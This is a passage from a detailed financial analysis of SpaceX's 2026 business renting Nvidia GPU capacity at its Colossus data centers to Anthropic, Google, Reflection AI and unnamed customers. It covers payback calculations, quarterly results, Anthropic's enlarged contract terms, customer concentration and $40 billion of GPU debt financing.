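SpaceX also pays for some equipment before it can install it, so spending and delivery fall in different periods. A longer period reduces this problem. From the start of 2023 to March 2026, SpaceX and xAI's AI capital expenditure totaled $26.5 billion, and they ended with about 1.0 gigawatt, or $26.5 million per megawatt. At that rate, the two clusters at Colossus II would cost about $52,000 per GPU, which is plausible for a chip and its share of the building, power supply and network.

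That estimate could still be too high or too low. By March, SpaceX had probably paid for part of the next expansion of Colossus II, which would add at least 220,000 GPUs, so some of the $26.5 billion went to capacity that was not yet running. But SpaceX also leases some of its facilities and chips, and capital expenditure may not include the full cost of those leases.

If the $2.7 million construction figure is right, SpaceX has a cost advantage, but a smaller one than the draft implied. A competitor paying $12.3 million for construction and the same price for everything else would spend about $36 million per megawatt. SpaceX would spend only about a quarter less, because most of the money goes to chips and other equipment that both would have to buy.

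### Payback, recalculated

PitchBook's analysts estimated that Anthropic's rent would repay SpaceX's investment in under a month, or in 2.2 months if the data centers had cost twice the draft figure. The second result implies that Anthropic was renting about 500 megawatts, which is a good estimate. Anthropic had announced more than 300 megawatts at Colossus, and its other 105,000 GPUs would draw about 200 megawatts if they are the newer kind at Colossus II. But at 500 megawatts, the draft figure gives a payback of 1.1 months, slightly longer than the analysts reported.

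SpaceX also has to run the machines. If it pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity and needs 30% more power than the GPUs draw, for cooling and losses, electricity for Anthropic's 500 megawatts would cost about $38 million a month, only 3% of the fee. SpaceX has not disclosed its other running costs. The last column of the table allows $200 million a month for all running costs, including power, staff, repairs and rent on buildings, which is probably too high.

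| Basis for the cost | Cost per megawatt ($ million) | Cost of 500 megawatts ($ billion) | Months of full fee to repay it | Months after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted draft figure | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| PitchBook's doubled figure | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| AI spending in 2025, divided by capacity added | 25.5 | 12.7 | 10.2 | 12.1 |
| AI spending from 2023 to March 2026, divided by total capacity | 26.5 | 13.3 | 10.6 | 12.6 |
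| AI spending in the first quarter of 2026, divided by capacity added | 38.6 | 19.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |

With the chips included, the payback period is about a year. The first-quarter row shows a year and a half, but that estimate is the least reliable because SpaceX added only about 0.2 gigawatts that quarter and was probably paying for much more capacity than that.

A payback of one year is still excellent for machines that SpaceX expects to last five or six, but Anthropic could leave before SpaceX recovered its costs. On the June terms, Anthropic had committed to about $5 billion, plus at most another $2.5 billion for the ramp months. If building the capacity cost $13.3 billion, those payments would cover little more than half of it at best. On PitchBook's figures, SpaceX would have had its money back before Anthropic could leave.

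Depreciation reduces reported profit, but it does not belong in the payback calculation, which already counts the purchase price. Spreading the $13.3 billion purchase price over five to six years gives depreciation of about $200 million a month. After depreciation and another $200 million in running costs, SpaceX would keep about $850 million of the $1,250 million Anthropic pays each month, a margin of 68%. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were earning margins of a little over 30% on cloud computing, according to Fortune.

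The high price explains much of this margin. At the hourly prices that Mirae Asset Securities used for Colossus in May, the same 325,000 GPUs would bring in $620 million to $730 million a month. SpaceX's margin would then be 35% to 45%, and payback would take two to three years. A fall in rents to that level would matter much more than even large errors in the cost of power.

Payback mattered little in the decision to rent out Colossus. SpaceX had already bought the GPUs for Grok, so almost any rent above the running costs was better than leaving them idle. Payback matters more for new capacity, which SpaceX can still decide not to build.

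Google's contract is probably closer to that case. If its 110,000 GPUs are GB300s, they draw about 220 megawatts and would cost $5.8 billion to $8.5 billion at the two highest rates in the table. The upper end is more likely because the lower rate is an average that includes many older chips. Excluding running costs, Google's full fee would repay that amount in six to nine months, and its firm commitment covers six months. SpaceX was therefore taking less risk on Google than on Anthropic relative to what it had to spend, provided it could deliver the GPUs on time.

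## More customers and the first reported results (June to October 2026)

Ten days after its shares began trading, SpaceX had a third large tenant, Reflection AI, a startup barely two years old that develops open-source AI models. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection pays $150 million a month for Nvidia GB300 chips at Colossus II, from 1 July 2026 through 2029. The 42 payments would total $6.3 billion. After the first three months, either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, so Reflection had committed to about six months' rent, or $0.9 billion.

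SpaceX did not say how many GPUs Reflection was getting. At Google's price per GPU, $150 million a month would rent about 18,000 GPUs. The contract added only 7% to the fees Google and Anthropic had agreed to pay in June, but it showed that SpaceX could also rent to a much smaller company.

Nvidia had invested about $800 million in Reflection the year before, enough to cover five months of the rent. Because Nvidia was both selling chips to SpaceX and helping to fund a customer that rented them, Reflection's contract is weaker evidence of demand than Google's.

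### Two deals without a named customer

On its first earnings call as a public company, on 4 August, SpaceX (2026) said it had signed another $6.7 billion of cloud contracts in the first few weeks of the third quarter. The contracts covered six months and averaged $1.12 billion a month, with capacity starting to arrive in October. On 10 September, chief financial officer Bret Johnsen told a Goldman Sachs conference that SpaceX had closed a hosting deal earlier that month. The deal was worth $1.11 billion a month from 1 December, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026).

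The monthly amounts are almost the same, but the signing and starting dates differ, so these are probably separate deals. SpaceX did not name the customer for either. The News International treated the September customer as new and mentioned speculation, based on little evidence, that it was OpenAI.

The customer may have been Anthropic, which signed or amended several agreements with SpaceX between May and October. Anthropic's registration statement, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, puts its monthly fee at about $3.1 billion from December, $1.85 billion more than in June. That increase could cover either unnamed deal but not both in full, so at least some of the money from the two deals probably comes from another customer. Adding the December deal to Anthropic's new fee may count the same rent twice.

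The News International also described SpaceX's contracts as lasting about six months, while SpaceX's third-quarter report describes them as "typically three years". Both descriptions fit the June contracts, which had terms of about three years but allowed either side to leave after about six months.

### Whether Google received its GPUs

SpaceX had until 30 September to give Google access to about 110,000 GPUs, with a one-month grace period. No published source establishes whether it met the deadline or whether Google began paying the full $920 million a month in October.

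On the August call, Johnsen said that the Google and Anthropic deals would "start to ramp either later this quarter or in October". Anthropic was already paying by then, so he presumably meant additional capacity for Anthropic. The remark also suggests that SpaceX had delivered little or nothing to Google with eight weeks left.

SpaceX was installing enough chips to meet Google's order. Its GPUs' combined power draw rose from 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March to 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June. That 0.4-gigawatt increase is almost twice what Google's GPUs would draw if they are GB300s. But SpaceX was also supplying Anthropic and Reflection, and training Grok, so Google would not have received all of the new capacity.

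KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, a Reuters report from 20 October, lists Google among the companies whose contracts were bringing in revenue. Google's payments were still fairly small in the third quarter, as expected during its ramp period. 杨's *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that only two customers each supplied more than 10% of SpaceX's revenue. One was Anthropic and the other was probably a group of US government agencies. Google therefore supplied less than 10%, or $1.46 billion.

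If SpaceX had missed both dates, Google could have ended the agreement at the end of October. Four weeks later, Musk said Google wanted more capacity. SpaceX had probably delivered most of the order by then, judging by indirect evidence.

Press reports also describe SpaceX data centers that ran for months without backup power. Leaving out backup equipment might let SpaceX open a site sooner, but a power failure would then interrupt customers' work.

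### The results by quarter

SpaceX reported its third-quarter results on 20 October, having by then renamed the AI segment Super Intelligence. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) is the source of most of the third-quarter figures in the table.

| $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | 0.82 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| Connectivity revenue | 3.26 | 4.3 | 5.25 |
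| Space revenue | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.77 |
| **Total revenue** | **4.69** | **7.81** | **14.58** |
| AI share of revenue | 17% | 33% | 52% |
| AI operating income | −2.47 | −1.26 | 0.43 |
| Net income | −4.28 | −0.54 | 4.4 |
| Capital expenditure | 10.1 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Capital expenditure on AI | 7.7 | 15.8 | over 16.4 |

AI revenue grew more than ninefold in six months, and in the third quarter it exceeded Connectivity revenue for the first time since the listing. Analysts had expected AI revenue of $6.47 billion, about $1.1 billion less than the reported figure. SpaceX's total revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $27.1 billion, 45% more than in all of 2025.

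The net profit of $4.4 billion overstates how well the business did, because at least $1.6 billion of it came from outside operations, such as from interest, investment gains or tax. Operating income, which was $2.79 billion, is the better measure of what the rentals contributed.

Gerut compares the profit with a loss of $5.5 billion a year earlier, which is hard to reconcile with SpaceX's filings. The company lost $4.94 billion in 2025. StatMuse's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp Class A Common Stock* lists a loss of $528 million for the first quarter of that year, and SpaceX's August figures imply a loss of $1,008 million for the second. That leaves a loss of about $3.4 billion for the second half. A third-quarter loss of $5.5 billion would therefore require a fourth-quarter profit of about $2.1 billion, which is unlikely for a company that lost money in the other three quarters.

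### How much of the AI revenue was rent

The new cloud services agreements brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter, or 63% of the segment's revenue. The remaining $0.96 billion came from advertising, subscriptions and SpaceX's other AI products. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* describes the segment's money as coming almost entirely from renting out GPUs. That overstates rent's share of the total, but rent did account for about nine tenths of the increase from the first quarter.

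The $1.6 billion also puts an upper limit on the reduced fee for Anthropic's ramp period, which SpaceX had left out of its prospectus. Anthropic cannot have supplied more than that amount for May and June, when the full fee would have been $2.5 billion. Assuming SpaceX recognized the revenue as it billed it, Anthropic paid no more than about two thirds of the full fee on average.

The AI segment's third-quarter revenue is harder to break down because it also included sales by Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool. SpaceX had agreed in the second quarter to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and in August Musk said the deal had cleared almost all the regulatory hurdles. SpaceX's accounts included Cursor's sales only from the day the purchase closed. From then on, any fees Cursor paid SpaceX for computing no longer counted as revenue, because they were payments within one company.

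A rough breakdown is still possible. Anthropic supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*), or about $5.0 billion. Reflection's three payments add $0.45 billion. If Grok, X and the other existing products brought in the same $0.96 billion as in the second quarter, about $1.1 billion is left for Google's ramp fees, Cursor and any growth in the existing products.

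Rent was therefore between about $5.5 billion and $6.6 billion, depending on how much of that $1.1 billion came from Google. That is 73% to 87% of the AI segment's revenue and 38% to 45% of SpaceX's total revenue. The whole AI segment brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, so articles describing SpaceX as making more than half its money from renting out computing may have counted the entire segment as rent.

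### Profit

The AI segment had operating income of $431 million, its first profit since the listing. Connectivity, the Starlink segment, earned $2.37 billion on less revenue than AI, for an operating margin of 45% compared with AI's 6%. The Space segment roughly broke even, so Starlink still supplied about 85% of SpaceX's operating income.

SiliconANGLE reports that the AI segment earned $1.15 billion in the second quarter, after losing $609 million in the first, on an adjusted measure that excludes depreciation and share-based pay. The improvement of about $1.8 billion was slightly more than the new rent. SpaceX already had most of the chips Anthropic was using, so little of the rent went to extra costs.

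In the third quarter, only about a third of the additional revenue became operating income, compared with about 70% in the second quarter. Revenue rose by $5.0 billion, while AI costs (revenue minus operating income) rose by $3.3 billion, from $3.8 billion to $7.1 billion.

New chips explain part of the increase in costs. SpaceX spent $32 billion on AI capital expenditure from April to September. If it spreads that over five to six years, depreciation comes to $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion a quarter once everything is running, though some of it probably wasn't yet in September. Cursor added its own staff and computing costs, and SpaceX probably also has to charge part of the $60 billion purchase price against profit over several years.

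The 6% margin is therefore not the profit margin on the rentals, which could be very profitable while Grok and Cursor lose money. SpaceX does not report each business's costs separately, so although the results show that renting out existing GPUs helped a great deal, the return on newly bought ones remains uncertain.

### Spending after the listing

SpaceX spent $48.1 billion on capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026, including about $40 billion on AI. In August, Johnsen told analysts to expect the next two quarters to look much like the second. That would bring the year's total to about $67 billion, close to the $70 billion that analysts were expecting, according to Gerut.

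In June, the full fees from Anthropic and Google would have covered 84% of SpaceX's AI capital expenditure at its first-quarter pace. By the third quarter, rent was close to the full fees but covered only 33% to 40% of AI capital expenditure, because SpaceX had more than doubled that spending.

SpaceX's second-quarter revenue was 14.6% above analysts' forecasts (Patra and Kapadia, 2026, *SpaceX postQ*), but its shares fell 11% after the results, according to The Next Web. Fortune (2026) compared the reaction with investors' treatment of Alphabet and Tesla, whose heavy spending had also alarmed them.

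Johnsen argued in defense that new computing capacity was paying for itself in less than a year, so he compared chips to the cost of goods a company sells. SpaceX's own figures allow a rough check. In the second quarter, it spent $15.8 billion on AI and added about 0.4 gigawatts, or roughly $39 per watt of GPU power. If Google's chips are GB300s, its full fee comes to about $50 per watt a year, and SpaceX would recover its spending in nine to ten months. At Anthropic's June price of about $30 per watt a year, it would take almost 16 months.

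So the claim is believable for new chips at Google's price, before running costs, but less believable as an average for everything SpaceX rents out. Musk guessed that Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, would bring in $30 to $50 per watt. He did not give a period, but if he meant per year, his range runs almost exactly from Anthropic's June price to Google's.

A JP Morgan analyst asked whether SpaceX could keep charging such high prices. Musk answered that production of memory chips, which he considered the main bottleneck, was growing by about 20% a year while demand was growing by 200% or more. He expected prices to rise, even for older chips, because smaller AI models were becoming more useful. Musk has an interest in this forecast, but SpaceX's new contracts since June are some evidence for it. The argument is weaker for 2028 or 2029, because high prices should have increased supply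 by then.

SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, enough to last about six quarters at its second-quarter cash burn, which The Information put at $16 billion. Wallstreetcn reported on 26 October that, according to Musk, SpaceX had also completed $40 billion of debt financing for GPUs, most of which it can repay early. Musk argued that lenders had almost stopped financing companies with no substantial revenue outside AI data centers, and that SpaceX was different because of Starlink and its launch business. If he is right, some of SpaceX's competitors will struggle to build data centers, and the shortage that supports SpaceX's rents could last longer.

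SpaceX's plans for 2027 would cost far more. It expected to have over 2 gigawatts running by the end of 2026, and Musk said it might have closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 a year later. Adding at least 5.5 gigawatts would cost about $217 billion at the second-quarter rate. Analysts expected SpaceX to spend less than that even in 2028, when they forecast $197.4 billion. Either they did not believe Musk's target, or they expected SpaceX to lease much of the capacity or build it more cheaply.

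Musk thought training Grok might eventually take about 10% of SpaceX's computing capacity, with the rest used to run finished models or rented to other companies. In May, SpaceX had presented the rentals as a way to use capacity that Grok did not need. By August, it was building capacity largely for customers, and it would have much more to lose if they left.

### The June projection against the results

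In June, reporters calculated an annual run rate of $26 billion, or $6.5 billion a quarter. Third-quarter rent of $5.5 billion to $6.6 billion almost reached that level before Google's full fee began, because Anthropic paid about $1.3 billion more than its June contract provided for and Reflection added $0.45 billion. Under the June contracts alone, rent would have been $3.75 billion plus Google's ramp fees.

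The projection was therefore too low, for reasons that were not in the June filings. It was more misleading about the rest of SpaceX, because it added the rent to an unchanged 2025 business and so made renting data centers to AI companies look like SpaceX's main business. In the third quarter, revenue other than rent was $8.0 billion to $9.1 billion, an annual rate of $32 billion to $36 billion. That is well above $26 billion, mostly because of Starlink and partly because of Cursor. If the rentals had stayed at the June level, they would have supplied less than half of revenue.

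Under the June terms, SpaceX's 2026 rent could not have exceeded its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion, but with the later contracts it could. SpaceX earned $7.1 billion to $8.2 billion in rent through September, so it would need another $10.5 billion to $11.6 billion in the fourth quarter to match that revenue. The June contracts and Reflection would supply about $7.0 billion. The rest would have to come from Anthropic's additional capacity and the two unnamed deals, which may or may not bring in enough.

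### The $100 billion goal

On the August call, Johnsen said SpaceX was on course for an annual run rate of $100 billion by the end of 2026, including Cursor, a much larger target than the June one. He repeated the goal in September. He defined the run rate as the revenue SpaceX expected in December multiplied by twelve, so to reach the target SpaceX has to bring in about $8.3 billion that month from all its businesses. Johnsen expected growth in all three segments, with cloud services contributing most.

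Revenue averaged $4.9 billion a month in the third quarter, an annual run rate of $58 billion. SpaceX needs about $3.5 billion more a month. Anthropic's monthly fee is due to be $1.4 billion above its third-quarter average by December, and Google's full fee could add as much as $0.9 billion. The September deal would add another $1.1 billion if it is with a different customer. Together these increases could reach $3.4 billion a month, which would almost be enough without any growth in Starlink, Grok or Cursor.

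If the September deal is part of Anthropic's new fee, the same calculation gives a run rate of about $86 billion. A first full quarter of Cursor would probably add several billion, and so would Starlink, since Connectivity revenue grew by almost $1 billion in the third quarter alone. The $6.7 billion of contracts from July might supply the rest, unless they are also with Anthropic. Musk told analysts that the goal was "not a question mark" and that SpaceX would reach it if it "basically did nothing". He exaggerated, because SpaceX still had to install the chips on time, but the third-quarter results make the goal realistic.

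SpaceX did not include a full-year forecast in its October results, and its December revenue will not be public until it reports on the fourth quarter. Musk has brought forward his forecast of $1 trillion in actual revenue from 2031 to 2030. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this would require revenue to grow tenfold from the December goal in three or four years. The contracts signed so far provide very little evidence about whether that will happen, because most of their fees are not firm for even one year. Google can give notice after December, the month SpaceX chose for measuring its run rate.

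## Anthropic's enlarged contract and SpaceX's dependence on it (September to December 2026)

Anthropic was preparing its own public share offering in the autumn of 2026, and its filings gave investors their first account of the SpaceX contracts from the customer. Reuters saw a draft in late September, and IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) relays the Reuters finding that Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $84.5 billion on Nvidia GPUs in SpaceX's data centers, almost twice the roughly $45 billion implied by the May terms. The S-1 that Anthropic published on 26 October listed a maximum of $120.5 billion.

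### How the terms grew

Anthropic wrote that it had "entered into and amended several agreements" with SpaceX between May and October. Cape Fear Advisors compared the resulting terms with those in SpaceX's June prospectus.

| | June 2026 (SpaceX's prospectus) | October 2026 (Anthropic's S-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, once SpaceX delivers all the capacity (expected in December) |
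| Headline contract value | $43.75–46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End of the term | May 2029 | "Into 2029" |
| GPUs | About 325,000 | Not disclosed |
| First day for notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest end | Early November 2026 | Early April 2027 and the end of May 2027 |

Either side can still cancel on 90 days' notice, but only after a longer initial period. Anthropic gave only the months in which the non-cancelable periods end, so the exits could fall up to a month later than the table shows.

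The monthly fee is about two and a half times the June figure. At Google's price per GPU, the extra $1.85 billion a month would cover about 221,000 more GPUs. SpaceX had been planning an expansion of about that size at Colossus II, though nothing in either company's filings connects that expansion to the higher fee.

The $120.5 billion doesn't fit a contract ending in May 2029. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic would reach that total between late July and early December 2029, depending on what it paid during the ramp. A narrower estimate is possible from SpaceX's quarterly reports, which suggest that Anthropic had paid about $6.6 billion by the end of September. If it paid between $1.7 billion and $3.1 billion in each of October and November, it would reach the total in late October or November 2029. So either the contracts now last about half a year longer than they did in June,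 or the "up to" figure includes about $15 billion to $17 billion that Anthropic does not expect to spend.

Anthropic has committed to only 10% to 15% of the headline value. It owes between $12.4 billion and $18.6 billion from the start of December to the earliest dates on which the two agreements can end. The exact amount depends on how the fee is divided between the agreements, which neither company has disclosed. The commitment is at least twice what it was in June, so the new terms made SpaceX's income more secure as well as larger.

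### Customer B

SpaceX has not named Anthropic in any filing since the prospectus, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It identifies its largest customers only by letter in its quarterly reports. "Customer B" supplied 19.5% of revenue in the second quarter and 34.5%, or about $5.03 billion, in the third. On 29 October, Bloomberg identified Customer B as Anthropic, citing one person familiar with the matter. Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX did not respond, Stanciuc reports.

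SpaceX's own figures and Bloomberg's source together leave little doubt that Customer B is Anthropic. Customer B supplied 24.2% of SpaceX's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, or $6.55 billion. Its second- and third-quarter payments add up to the same amount, so it paid almost nothing in the first quarter, which is consistent with Anthropic signing in May. Customer B's $1.52 billion in the second quarter was nearly all of the $1.6 billion that SpaceX's new cloud agreements brought in, and no other tenant had received much capacity by then.

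The $1.52 billion is also roughly what Anthropic paid in its ramp period, 61% of the full fee for May and June.

In the third quarter, Anthropic supplied two thirds of the revenue of SpaceX's AI segment and probably between 76% and 91% of the company's total rental revenue. At the end of September, one customer, presumably Anthropic, accounted for 27.7% of what customers owed SpaceX.

SpaceX has long relied on one large buyer, the US government. The company's second-largest customer, probably several federal agencies counted together, supplied 16.6% of third-quarter revenue, down from about a fifth in 2025, as 杨 (2026) reports for Wallstreetcn. Revenue from the agencies still rose, from an average of about $1 billion a quarter in 2025 to about $2.4 billion. Musk expects NASA alone to supply less than 5% of revenue in 2026.

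The government has few alternatives to SpaceX for launches, whereas Anthropic buys computing from at least half a dozen companies. SpaceX's revenue from Anthropic is therefore less secure than its revenue from NASA, even if both contracts allow cancellation.

SpaceX told the SEC staff in June that its business did not substantially depend on Anthropic. A third of revenue is still well short of "the major part" in the SEC's example of substantial dependence. If SpaceX reaches its goal of about $8.3 billion in December revenue, Anthropic's full fee would be 37% of it. Lower revenue from the rest of the company would raise that share.

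### The monthly total from December

In June, SpaceX had contracts for $2.17 billion a month in rent at full fees. By December the figure is at least $4.17 billion, if SpaceX has delivered everything on time.

| Customer | Monthly fee ($ billion) | First day for notice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.10 | January and March 2027 |
| Google | 0.92 | After 31 December 2026 |
| Reflection AI | 0.15 | October 2026 |
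| **Total from named customers** | **4.17** | |
| Unnamed customer, signed in September | 1.11 | Not disclosed |
| **Total including the unnamed customer** | **5.28** | |

The higher total may count some rent twice, because the unnamed customer could be Anthropic. The headline value of Anthropic's contract rose by $36 billion between the draft that Reuters saw and the published S-1. Spread over the 30 months from December 2026 to May 2029, the increase would be $1.2 billion a month, close to the unnamed customer's $1.11 billion. The similarity suggests a link, but the earlier rise to $84.5 billion works out to a similar monthly amount and would fit the unnamed contracts SpaceX signed in July just as well.

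If the July and September contracts are separate deals, they add up to about $0.4 billion a month more than the increase in Anthropic's fee, so the true total is probably above $4.5 billion.

Rent of $4.17 billion a month is $50 billion a year, and $5.28 billion a month is $63 billion a year. Like the $26 billion run rate in June, these figures don't show how much rent is guaranteed. By the end of March 2027 at the latest, each of the three named customers will be able to give notice, and SpaceX will be able to count on only about 90 days of their rent, or $12.5 billion. Anthropic pays 74% of the $4.17 billion, so it accounts for most of the risk.

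### Whether Anthropic can pay

Anthropic's revenue was $16,956 million in the third quarter, 47% more than in the second, but the company had an operating loss of $567 million. In its revised S-1 of 2 November, quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. It said the short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing on multi-year contracts. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

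Anthropic did not name the supplier of the short-term computing. Cape Fear Advisors noted that the $5.0 billion almost equals what Customer B paid SpaceX, but was reluctant to go beyond Bloomberg's reporting. Most of the $5.0 billion is probably the money Customer B paid SpaceX. SpaceX is the only supplier named in Anthropic's filings whose contracts either party can end on 90 days' notice.

Anthropic spent about 30% of its third-quarter revenue on rent to SpaceX. The full fee from December is $9.3 billion a quarter, equal to 55% of third-quarter revenue. Anthropic needs about $4.3 billion more revenue a quarter to cover the increase. Its quarterly revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, so another rise of that size would be enough if its other costs did not increase.

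Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose 77% in the third quarter, to $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48%. It expected to pay $69.8 billion on all its commitments in the twelve months after September. Its third-quarter revenue was $67.8 billion at an annual rate, less than those payments, so Anthropic has to keep growing or raise money to meet its obligations.

How easily Anthropic can afford these commitments depends on how fast it grows. Cape Fear Advisors projected $193.6 billion of revenue over those twelve months if Anthropic kept up its third-quarter growth rate, and $81.7 billion if growth slowed sharply. Anthropic could easily afford the commitments at the higher figure, but at the lower one they would leave only about $12 billion for salaries and everything else. The rent to SpaceX would then be one of the few large costs Anthropic could cancel quickly.

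Anthropic was also about to raise cash in a share offering that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected to set a record. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to miss a payment in the next few months. SpaceX has more reason to worry that Anthropic will find a cheaper alternative.

### Whether Anthropic will stay

Anthropic has far more computing on order from others than from SpaceX. Parekh lists the amounts in its draft filing:

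- more than $160 billion for AI chips from Broadcom;
- $111 billion from Google's cloud business;
- $110 billion from Amazon's;
- up to $86 billion from two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda;
- $31 billion from Microsoft.

Some of these contracts run for many more years than SpaceX's, so the totals are of little use for estimating how much Anthropic will pay each supplier in 2027.

Anthropic is also arranging its own data centers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Anthropic Direct, a program in which partners find the sites and power and run the buildings while Anthropic leases the equipment for five years. The rent comes to $125.2 billion before interest. Anthropic has software that assigns work to different kinds of chips at different suppliers, which should make it easier to move off SpaceX's machines.

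Anthropic told investors in both versions of its S-1 that Anthropic Direct would let it "backfill the short-term compute" with cheaper long-term capacity. This statement, for which Anthropic is legally responsible, supports Cape Fear Advisors' view that Anthropic would drop SpaceX first.

In November the intention seemed to become more definite. *Musk* (2026), an article on the Serbian site Naslovi.net, reports that Anthropic executives had told analysts they would not extend the SpaceX deal beyond the second quarter of 2027. Both earliest exit dates fall in that quarter. The account of these private conversations is secondhand, but it fits the filings. The executives were also preparing a share offering, which gave them a reason to assure analysts that Anthropic's most expensive computing was temporary.

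Musk replied on 12 November that SpaceX would be glad to take the capacity back, but that he thought the opposite would happen, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). About a week later, he said Anthropic had indicated that it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts.

An order for 10 gigawatts would be about six times the 1.7 gigawatts or so that SpaceX had installed at the end of September for itself and all its customers. IT之家 reports that SpaceX expected 10 gigawatts to bring in $300 billion to $500 billion, which matches the $30 to $50 per watt that Musk mentioned in August if he meant per year. Even $300 billion a year is more than four times Anthropic's annualized revenue. Anthropic could take 10 gigawatts only over several years, at a much lower price, or after growing several times larger. Musk may have been describing an early conversation about what Anthropic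 would like to have, and Anthropic has not confirmed even that.

The two accounts are compatible. Anthropic could let the expensive short-term contracts end and sign a longer, cheaper one with the same landlord. It may also have trouble leaving by mid-2027, because much of the replacement capacity is uncertain. Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in total commitments, $213.8 billion can be terminated or depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that amount after September 2027. If Lambda fails to secure the lease on one facility, a $34.9 billion commitment ends.

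Anthropic's firmer long-term commitments are also too small to make SpaceX's capacity easy to replace. Cape Fear Advisors estimates payments on these commitments at about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027, while SpaceX's full fee is $37 billion a year. SpaceX charges more for the same computing, so its share of Anthropic's capacity is smaller than its share of the bill, though still large. If demand for Claude keeps growing, Anthropic will probably keep at least part of the SpaceX capacity past the middle of 2027 and use its right to leave to push the price down.

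### Starlink, rockets and $40 billion of debt

Musk has responded to worries about Anthropic by arguing that Starlink and the launch business make SpaceX safer than a neocloud, and that SpaceX can use or rent out any capacity Anthropic gives back.

Musk made the first argument on 25 October, when he announced the $40 billion of debt for GPUs. According to Reuters' *Musk says SpaceX raised $40 billion in debt for GPUs* (2026), he also credited SpaceX's investment-grade rating, meaning that rating agencies consider default unlikely. He predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" for more than 200 neoclouds and said SpaceX would not buy any of them.

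Credit had become harder for neoclouds to get. MarketWatch's *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (2026) reports that investors had grown anxious about the sector's borrowing and that the bonds of CoreWeave, one of the best-known neoclouds, were under pressure. Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips*, places SpaceX between mature companies such as Google and Meta and startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic. That seems right, because SpaceX can borrow on a scale that most neoclouds cannot but doesn't have Google's profits.

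Starlink earns enough to cover the interest on the new debt, so losing Anthropic as a customer would not by itself put SpaceX in danger of default. SpaceX has not disclosed the rate on that debt. At the 5.9% average on the notes it sold in June, interest on $40 billion would be about $2.4 billion a year, roughly what the Connectivity segment earned in the third quarter alone.

But Starlink cannot pay for the expansion, so SpaceX is relying on rent, debt and cash from its share offering. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* puts fourth-quarter capital spending at up to $40 billion, about twice the third quarter's and about 17 times what Connectivity earned. Losing Anthropic would cost SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, more than three times the whole company's third-quarter operating income. Musk is right that SpaceX is safer than a neocloud, but its plans for 2027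 depend on tenants almost as much as a neocloud's would.

### Renting the capacity again

Some recent evidence supports the other half of SpaceX's answer. Since June, SpaceX has signed Reflection and at least one customer it has not named, and Anthropic has agreed to pay more. Musk says Google wants more capacity too. Udinmwen reports that Musk has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, SpaceX's image and video generator, and warned engineers that wasting GPUs could get them fired, which suggests that SpaceX does not have idle machines.

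But if rent is worth more to SpaceX than Grok Imagine, taking capacity back for Grok would not fully make up for losing a tenant. SpaceX could use the machines itself, but it would no longer have the rent that was paying for new ones.

Finding another tenant will also become harder as SpaceX adds computing capacity. Musk expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and about 10 more in 2027, and said the total could ideally exceed 20. The Japanese bank Nomura estimated in late November that SpaceX had been Nvidia's largest customer since the middle of the year. According to 钛媒体's *Anthropic要跑？*, Nomura expects SpaceX to take 20% to 40% of the NVL72 racks, cabinets of 72 linked GPUs, that Nvidia ships in 2027. 钛媒体 argues that Musk is buying capacity much faster than SpaceX can use it and needs large tenants more than ever. By 2027, SpaceX may be adding enough capacity to ease the shortage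 that its lawyers could point to in June.

Musk made his $40 billion announcement in a reply to the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who had warned that financing problems and construction delays could leave AI computing capacity idle in 2027. Musk agreed. The effect on SpaceX depends heavily on why the capacity is idle. Chips stored in warehouses for lack of powered buildings do not compete with SpaceX's running data centers and may even support its prices, but finished data centers without customers would compete directly, especially if a failing neocloud had to rent out its GPUs at any price it could get.

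The pressure on CoreWeave's bonds is evidence about lenders' confidence rather than GPU rental prices. The best evidence on rental prices so far comes from SpaceX's own contracts, which point to strong demand through at least the spring. But if SpaceX had to replace Anthropic with customers paying half as much, it would lose about $4.7 billion a quarter, more than its entire third-quarter operating income.

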